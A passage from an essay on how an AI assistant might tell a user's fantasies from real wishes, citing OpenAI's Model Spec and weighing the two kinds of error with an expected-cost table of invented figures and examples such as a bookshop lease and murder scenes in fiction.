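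The Spec also warns against the opposite mistake, reading too much into people. Under the Spec, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as her decision. This would rule out an assistant that dismissed Nora's denials because it believed she had a hidden wish to dominate.

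But the Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company admits that its models don't yet fully behave this way. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The companion chatbot that one user treats as a character and another as a partner is a difficult case. The two users might give the same instruction, and a model that simply followed it could please the first and harm the second.

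### Two kinds of mistake

With any of these methods, a system will sometimes mistake a fantasy for a real wish, or a real wish for a fantasy. Reducing one error usually increases the other, so the right balance depends on how likely the wish is to be real and how much harm each error would do.

Let p be the probability that the wish is real, F the harm from treating a fantasy as a real wish, and W the harm from dismissing a real wish. Treating the wish as real has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and dismissing it has an expected harm of pW. The table gives invented values for three cases.

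| Case | p | F | W | Expected cost of treating it as a wish | Expected cost of dismissing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora imagines a seaside bookshop, and the assistant could mention a lease | 50% | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Nora plays a tyrant, and the assistant could advise her to be harsher at work | 1% | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| A woman writes story after story about leaving her husband, and the assistant could offer practical help | 10% | 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

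The assistant should dismiss the tyranny and take the other two seriously. The woman's stories are probably just stories, but if they aren't, help would be so valuable that even a 10% chance is enough to justify offering it.

Asking can be better than either option. If a tactful question carries a penalty of 0.2 and gets an honest answer, it is the best choice for the bookshop and for the woman writing about her husband. It isn't worth asking Nora whether she wants tyranny, because dismissing that possibility already carries almost no penalty. Asking is most useful when the answer is uncertain and something important depends on it.

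Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a similar rule for systems that suggest places to visit. Their system recommends an outing only if the probability that it will leave the person better off exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise it suggests something safer or makes no suggestion. They tested the rule on simulated travellers. They favour caution because people can't get back the time and money spent on a disappointing trip. The same reasoning supports a higher threshold for an assistant to sign a lease than to mention one.

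The chance that someone has a rare but terrible wish usually doesn't justify suspecting everyone who writes about it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who write murder scenes intends a real murder, and missing that person is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly treating a novelist as a suspect. If wrongly suspecting a novelist counts as 1 unit of harm, suspecting every writer has an expected harm of about 1 unit per writer, while ignoring the scenes has an expected harm of 0.1. Now suppose one writer has also begun to follow a real person home, and that this is 100 times as likely if the intention is real. The probability that this writer intends murder rises to about 1%, and the expected harm of ignoring it rises to about 10, so what the writer did outside the story changes the decision.

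Companies are likely to hear less about real wishes they dismissed as fantasy than about fantasies they mistook for real wishes. If the assistant dismisses the bookshop as another of Nora's stories and so never mentions a lease she would have signed, she won't know there was anything to complain about.
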